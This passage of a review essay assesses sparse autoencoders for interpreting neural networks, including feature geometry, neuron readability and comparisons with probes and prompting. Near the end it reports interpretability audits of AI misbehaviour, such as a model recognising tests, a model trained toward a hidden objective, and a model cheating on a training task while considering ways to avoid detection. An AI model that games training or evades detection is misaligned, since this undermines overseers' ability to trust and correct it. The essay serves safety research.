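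The group trained five types of autoencoder on one layer of Llama and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Reconstructing a curve took many more latents than the curve had dimensions, and the latents' ranges overlapped. Some of the latents for calendar years responded to the decade. Others responded to the last digit, so they became active again every ten years.

These findings count against the claim that each direction has its own meaning. They are consistent with the weaker claim that activations are sums of directions, since two directions are enough to span the plane a circle lies in. Gorton's curve-detecting latents in InceptionV1 also look like pieces of a circle.

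Bhalla and colleagues use the same geometry to defend autoencoders against earlier criticism. Two training runs can divide the same curve in different places, which would explain why different seeds give different latents. Changing a single latent can push an activation off the curve, which would explain weak steering. A description of one latent may also make little sense without its neighbours. In their view, an accurate reconstruction keeps the geometry, and only the division into latents is arbitrary.

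Under this defence, the meaningful unit is a group of latents rather than a single one, but the usual training objective does nothing to form such groups. The team tried to find them after training with a statistical model that estimates, for each pair of latents, whether one makes the other more or less likely to be active, given all the other latents. Latents that capture a curve together should make each other more likely to be active, while latents that tile it should make each other less likely to be. The method recovered known groups for colours, temperature and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, as others had done, failed. But the comparison covered only three concepts with three latents each, and the team calls the method a workaround until someone designs an autoencoder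 to find curves directly.

### Signs of dense structure in DINOv2

The DINOv2 dictionary allows 8 latents per token, so counting its active latents cannot show whether DINOv2 itself is sparse. Fel and colleagues looked for other signs that it departs from a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular directions:

- Three latents are active across the whole dataset. They show whether a token lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.
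- Decoder directions overlap more than random directions do, and they are concentrated in fewer dimensions.
- Some pairs of directions are almost exactly opposite, such as those for white shirts and black shirts.
- The patch tokens of a single image lie close to a surface with few dimensions and vary smoothly across objects. This remains true after the researchers remove information about position.

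A defender of the sparse view can explain much of this. Three dense latents out of 32,000 are a small exception. Latents cannot be negative, so an axis with two meaningful ends needs two latents with opposite directions. The overlap may come partly from the autoencoder, since minimizing reconstruction error favors placing more latents where activations vary most. The archetypal design may add to the overlap, since weighted averages of the same activations tend to be similar. The smooth surface within each image is harder to dismiss, because the group measured it directly on the activations.

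### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

Fel and colleagues propose a different structure that would produce these signs. They start from points called archetypes, which belong to groups called tiles. One tile might contain animals, another positions in the image and a third distances from the camera. A token's activation is a sum of mixtures, one from each of a few active tiles:

a = Σᵢ (wᵢ₁Aᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂Aᵢ₂ + …)

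Here Aᵢⱼ is archetype j of tile i. The weights within a tile are never negative and add up to 1. A token might be 0.9 rabbit and 0.1 fox, plus 0.5 left and 0.5 centre, plus 1.0 foreground. The possible mixtures within one tile fill a region with flat sides. The set of all sums that take one point from each region is the Minkowski sum of those regions.

Attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, computes something very similar. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the other tokens, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. But the network then adds this result to the token's running vector and passes the sum through an MLP, so attention alone doesn't determine the shape of the final activations.

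The group reports three pieces of evidence from DINOv2's last layer, which they call preliminary:

- The straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it.
- Mixtures of only ten archetypes reconstruct the tokens of an image with less error than a sparse autoencoder does.
- Archetypes tend to be active together in separate clusters, as tiles would be.

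The straight-line result does little to support the hypothesis. A sum of convex regions is also convex, so the line between two tokens that use the same tiles should stay inside that sum. The sparse view also predicts that straight lines leave the data, since the midpoint between two tokens with 8 active latents each can have 16 active latents. The archetype result has a different weakness. The group fitted new archetypes to each image, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images.

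A fairer test would fit one set of archetypes to many images and then use it to reconstruct new images, with as many stored numbers and active weights as the autoencoder has. Another test would use pairs of images that differ in one attribute. If "rabbit" and "fox" share a tile, raising one's weight must lower the other's, whereas in the linear view their strengths can change independently.

A third prediction is that steering an activation towards an archetype strengthens the concept until the activation reaches the archetype, after which the effect weakens. The linear view has no such limit. But later layers are non-linear and could weaken the effect of an extreme edit under either hypothesis, so this test would need to measure the activation's distance to the archetype as well as the output.

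Even if the hypothesis is true, activations from one layer may not reveal the tiles. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles that point in opposite directions, but it is also the sum of three line segments. The hexagon alone doesn't show which set of shapes produced it. Fel and colleagues suggest settling this with information from attention weights and earlier layers, which a standard autoencoder doesn't use.

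### The case for reading neurons directly

The neuron premise has faced the most direct challenge. In an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding architectural improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In this version, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

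If a shortage of neurons had forced the original network to mix features, the same number of neurons should have led to similar mixing in the new one. Versions that varied 300-fold in size were also readable. The smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related things one step at a time. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

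Cammarata also gives preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, treating a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata had started rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools account for some of the difference. For example, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated uses until researchers noticed that the next word was often "boat". The earlier tool had missed this because it looked only at preceding text. The percentages also depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one job.

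A companion paper from the same company, Goodfire, appeared on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They report three main results:

- **Sparsity.** Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
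- **Few roles.** The team traced which components drive each neuron and which ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- **Predictability.** From a written description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. Simulating the neuron's strong activity from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

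Telling matching passages from random text is an easy test to pass, and even Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen autoencoders did well on a similar one. The evidence about modes is more specific to neurons, but it should be compared with results for random directions in the same layer. If those directions had equally few modes, this property would not distinguish the neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis for this purpose.

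Replies soon followed. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
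| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's 92.2% figure also excludes a shared expert that processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. These counts show that a full account of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they don't measure whether those neurons have clear meanings.

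testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the matter of test data. Safety researchers want to anticipate surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron that has one job on ordinary text may have another there.

Other work supports Goodfire's position. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, although those inputs look like a random mixture. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

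Even if all of this holds up, there is still a good case for using autoencoders on the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. The residual stream has more need for compression because it must carry information from every layer in a limited number of dimensions, but superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The stream also has no natural neurons to interpret. Many autoencoders for language models and vision transformers are applied to the residual stream, so MLP neurons without superposition would make them unnecessary only if researchers could explain the stream through the neurons that write to it.

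For image encoders, the evidence from neurons is still limited. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, and Cammarata's result concerns a retrained version of it. Gorton's autoencoders separated some mixed neurons in the original InceptionV1 into simpler parts. Colin and colleagues' user study also favoured combined directions over neurons, but the study could have missed a neuron whose examples share a role rather than an appearance.

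### Recovery from reconstruction

Recovery can fail even when the other premises hold, as it did for most designs on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. They had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for chance matches. Meloux and colleagues see the same danger in the plausible latents that autoencoders find in untrained networks. They propose treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. They also ask whether the data could single out one explanation; the hexagon suggests that this is sometimes impossible.

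Defenders can point to latents whose effects researchers predicted before running the network. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each latent's decoder direction with the weights that turn a language model's final activation into scores for the next word. They called a latent semantic if the ten words it should promote most were closely related and a few words stood out clearly. They then set such latents to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88% to 100% of the comparisons, depending on the layer, this changed the score of the predicted word more than removing a similarly strong latent that had failed the test.

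On average, about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 models passed. This fraction is a poor estimate of how many latents are meaningful, because Liu and Deng set each of their three thresholds at the median of one layer, so no more than half of that layer's latents could pass. A latent that fails may still have a function, such as directing the next layer's attention towards certain tokens. Autoencoders are trained to reconstruct those signals too, whether or not they correspond to anything a person would name.

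## Usefulness compared with simpler methods

Because nobody knows a network's true features, researchers have also judged autoencoders by how well they do tasks that other methods can do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that if autoencoders help people understand networks, they should improve results on some real task. The fair comparison is with the simplest method that does the same task. For detecting a concept, this is usually a linear probe, and for making a language model write about something, it is a prompt.

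### Classifiers built from latents

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the activation of the last token at one layer. Ordinary probes used this activation directly. To build a probe from latents, the group followed four steps:

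1. Encode the activations with an autoencoder from Gemma Scope.
2. For each latent, compare its average value on the "yes" examples with its average on the "no" examples.
3. Keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those latents.

The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

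Reporting the best test score from many probes would favour whichever method had the most variants. The group therefore chose the method for each task by its score on validation data. They did this first with five ordinary methods, then with latents as an additional option. With plenty of balanced data, latents scored best on validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average test score.

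The group had expected latents to help more when the data were poor, since a probe with a few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to fit noise. They made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Problem | How the group created it | Result for latents |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | As few as 2 training examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped at random | No average gain |
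| Changed inputs | Eight tasks with translated or altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

In one of the altered tasks, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations. When the group tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

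An earlier experiment at Anthropic found a slight advantage for latents. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which latents did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probe a comparable improvement by letting it learn which tokens to weight most, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong alternative.

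Latents did better in one unusual case. A single latent that fires on ungrammatical text often contradicted the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. When three language models were used to vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label for 25% of them. The latent matched the vote on these disputed sentences far more often than logistic regression did. But the two methods had about the same accuracy across all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones. Logistic regression had also flagged sentences with wrong labels, so researchers could have found the problem without an autoencoder.

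### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a task that matters for safety, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat model. Some requests used "jailbreaks", wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team trained the probes on some jailbreaks and used different ones in the final test. The test also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

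A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.999 on new kinds of request. Single autoencoder latents did much worse. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Part of the problem was that reconstruction lost information. The team trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations instead of on a few latents. Compared with a probe on the original activations, the AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on new ones. An autoencoder that seems to preserve a concept on familiar data can therefore lose information needed to detect it in new data.

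Looking at individual latents did help the team find a flaw in their data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and other differences between the sets before the final comparison, and these corrections also helped the linear probe.

The team decided to put less effort into basic research on autoencoders. Besides their own experiment, they cited other groups' reports of failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge, recurring problems such as absorption, and the fact that the few clear successes were in narrow settings. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

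Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this kind of probing does not test whether an autoencoder has decomposed activations correctly, because even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. This is a good objection to treating the results as evidence about the network's features, but the linear probe is still more accurate and takes less compute for detecting harmful requests.

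### Steering against prompting

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues) showed that a latent could make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for 500 concepts at each of four locations in two Gemma models. The concepts came from published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each was supposed to have its own latent. For methods that need examples, a language model wrote 72 texts containing each concept, and the Gemma models supplied 72 without it.

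To test steering, they gave the model an ordinary instruction and changed its activations while it answered. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, while a zero on any of them gives an overall score of 0. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing in the concept if this ruins the answer. These are the averages over the four locations:

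| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen from the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

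Much of the failure in detection came from the labels. Choosing a latent by its activity on the examples, instead of by its label, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a good detector with a different label. But a classifier that only counted words did about as well, so this was an easy test. Choosing latents by activity didn't improve steering, and subtracting one average activation from another steered the models better than latents chosen either way.

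Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had used the wrong latents. They matched latents to the tags users give their questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. After removing latents with little direct effect on the output, they kept up to 50 of the best matches for each site. With these latents, steering scores on several sites came close to AxBench's result for LoRA but remained below those for prompting.

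This shows that some latents steer much better than the AxBench average. It is weaker evidence about the method as a whole, because the selection kept only concepts that had a well-matched latent. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, and the new ones seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Selecting the latents also required labelled examples, and one of the main reasons to use an autoencoder is to avoid needing them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and see it as more useful for checking labels than for products.

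### Concepts that nobody listed

In the main defence of autoencoders, *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept most of these results but point out that all the failed tasks start from a concept the researcher can already name. They argue that autoencoders are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. A linear probe cannot answer such questions because the researcher has to choose the concept before training it.

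Their best-tested example is HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It looks for properties of texts that predict an outcome:

1. Turn each text into one vector with an embedding model, and train a TopK autoencoder on the vectors.
2. Use a regression with an L1 penalty to select latents that predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, and treat the description as a hypothesis.

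Headlines that mention surprise or shock, for example, got more engagement, and those containing a question for the reader got less. The group also studied restaurant ratings and the party of speakers in the US Congress. Across the three tasks, 45 of 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. HypotheSAEs cost less than a tenth as much as recent methods that rely on language models throughout, and about as much as BERTopic, a standard tool for grouping texts by topic. Its cost is low because one pass through the autoencoder computes every latent for a text, whereas a language model would have to check each concept separately.

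A description can fail to predict the outcome even if its latent does. For outcomes between 0 and 1, let S be the difference between the average outcome when something is present and when it is absent. Movva and colleagues prove that

|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m) / r

where m is the lower of the description's precision and recall, and r is the share of texts without the concept or the share on which the latent is inactive, whichever is lower. Suppose a latent is active on 10% of headlines and these score 0.30 higher on average. If the description also applies to 10% and has a precision and recall of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, so headlines that fit the description must score at least 0.19 higher. At 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.33 and the formula guarantees nothing.

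Unreliable latents are less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Once a latent has suggested the concept "mentions surprise", researchers can label headlines for surprise directly instead of relying on the latent. A latent that misses half of all surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to a correct hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis against the labels can show that it is false, but can't reveal concepts that the dictionary missed.

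Peng and colleagues' other main example comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used a method closely related to sparse autoencoders. When a language model had finished the first line of a rhyming couplet, a unit for "rabbit" was already active, and the model later ended the second line with "rabbit". Changing the model's activations confirmed that it had planned the rhyme. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point. But this case study didn't test a competing method, so it doesn't show that an autoencoder was necessary.

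Other researchers have used latents to compare models. For example, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that Grok-4 asks users for more context much more often than GPT-5 does. Counting such requests in the two models' answers would test this.

Peng and colleagues' distinction explains the results of AxBench and most of the probing studies, where the concept was given and labelled examples were available. It doesn't explain every failure, because finding a flaw in a dataset is a kind of discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could do that too. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, one latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 by responding mostly to full stops, which led the group to notice that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. They later got the same clue by running an ordinary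 probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active.

Sparse autoencoders have also had some success with known concepts. SAeUron, for example, uses them to remove named styles and objects from an image generator. Peng and colleagues accept such cases and claim only that autoencoders have a greater advantage in discovering unknown concepts.

Marks describes another use, for cases where a researcher can name a concept but has no examples that isolate it. In one experiment, a classifier had to predict people's professions from biographies, and gender was a misleading cue because it matched profession throughout the training data. Marks and his colleagues identified latents related to gender by reading each latent's top examples, then removed those latents. This required no new labels. A linear probe could not have separated gender from profession with that data.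 However, deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

### Known and unknown concepts in images

In image encoders, too, supervised probes do better on concepts with labels, as Klotz and colleagues found for birds and everyday scenes.

Olson and colleagues (2025) reach more positive conclusions in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, which covers image encoders, diffusion models, and models that combine images with language. They report that latents improve generalisation to unfamiliar kinds of images, help detect such images, and partly reflect how categories nest within each other. The claim about generalisation conflicts with what Kantamneni's and Smith's groups found for text. Images and text may differ in this respect, but the strength of the competing probes also matters,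 as the experiment with pooled tokens showed.

For image generation, Olson and colleagues steer the diffusion model by editing latents in its text encoder, the part that processes the prompt. The simplest alternative is therefore to rewrite the prompt. Editing a latent is worth the extra effort only if it allows finer control or reveals a property that a user wouldn't have thought to mention. Their automated search for understandable attributes is closer to the second purpose.

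Science offers a better test of discovery, since researchers often have more images than they can inspect and do not know what to look for. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes ranking latents by their relevance to a scientific question, so that a biologist needs to inspect only a few. In ecological images, the method picked out parts of animals' bodies without labels for those parts, and existing annotations confirmed the matches. Biologists already knew this anatomy, so the result shows that the method can recover known structure, which is a reasonable first step towards finding something new.

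Many other studies mainly offer recognisable pictures. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92% accuracy. Sharma selected eight latents that were easy to interpret, including one for the struts between a biplane's wings and one for the windows of business jets, and compared the effect of suppressing each with that of suppressing a random latent. This goes further than showing the images that activate each latent most strongly, but the eight are hand-picked and correspond to parts that aircraft enthusiasts already know. Some also respond to several things, such as landing gear and engines.

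A more useful result would be a latent that reveals an unexpected cue, such as an airline's livery. Researchers could then repaint the aircraft in test images to check whether the model relies on the livery. Joseph and colleagues came close to this in their work on CLIP, but they started with cues they already knew were misleading.

### How developers examine their own models

AI companies have reason to look for unexpected concepts, because a model may have learned something its developers did not intend. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Sparse autoencoders helped, but Marks, who worked on the project, notes that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. That search is much simpler but requires access to the training data.

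Anthropic also used autoencoders to study Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model's system card, a September 2025 report on its abilities and risks, describes a search for latents whose activity in scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour increased during training. Some of these latents responded to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model had learned to recognise tests. When researchers suppressed such latents, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, so reading its answers would have raised the same concern. The latents also let the researchers test whether this recognition affected its behaviour, including when the model did not mention it.

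This use has continued, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes early work on autoencoders for averages over whole turns of a conversation. Averaging suits an auditor who wants to know what a long exchange was about and doesn't need a separate list of latents for every token.

### Explanations in sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced an alternative to sparse autoencoders that replaces the list of latents with text. One part of the system turns an activation into a written explanation, and another turns the explanation back into an activation. An explanation is judged by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from it, so training needs no human descriptions.

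Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives two examples from the company's own models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the autoencoders' explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations mentioned ways of avoiding detection.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on an automated benchmark, in which AI agents investigate a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read the explanations did better than the baselines. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which the simple search in the earlier auditing experiment needed.

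The main risk is that an explanation may be fluent but wrong. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the explanations can include false claims and change with the layer. Accurate reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because a false sentence can still contain enough information to reconstruct most of an activation. For example, an explanation might name the wrong city but correctly convey that the text is about travel. In some cases, researchers edited an explanation, converted it back into an activation and saw the model's output change as expected, which is good evidence for those explanations but doesn't verify the others.

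Wrong labels on a sparse autoencoder's latents are easier to catch than wrong written explanations of activations, because a latent works the same way for every input. Researchers can check its label on thousands of examples and reuse the result, whereas each written explanation applies to one activation and needs its own check. However, text can describe a combination of concepts that has no latent of its own, and an auditor can read it without first labelling a dictionary of latents.
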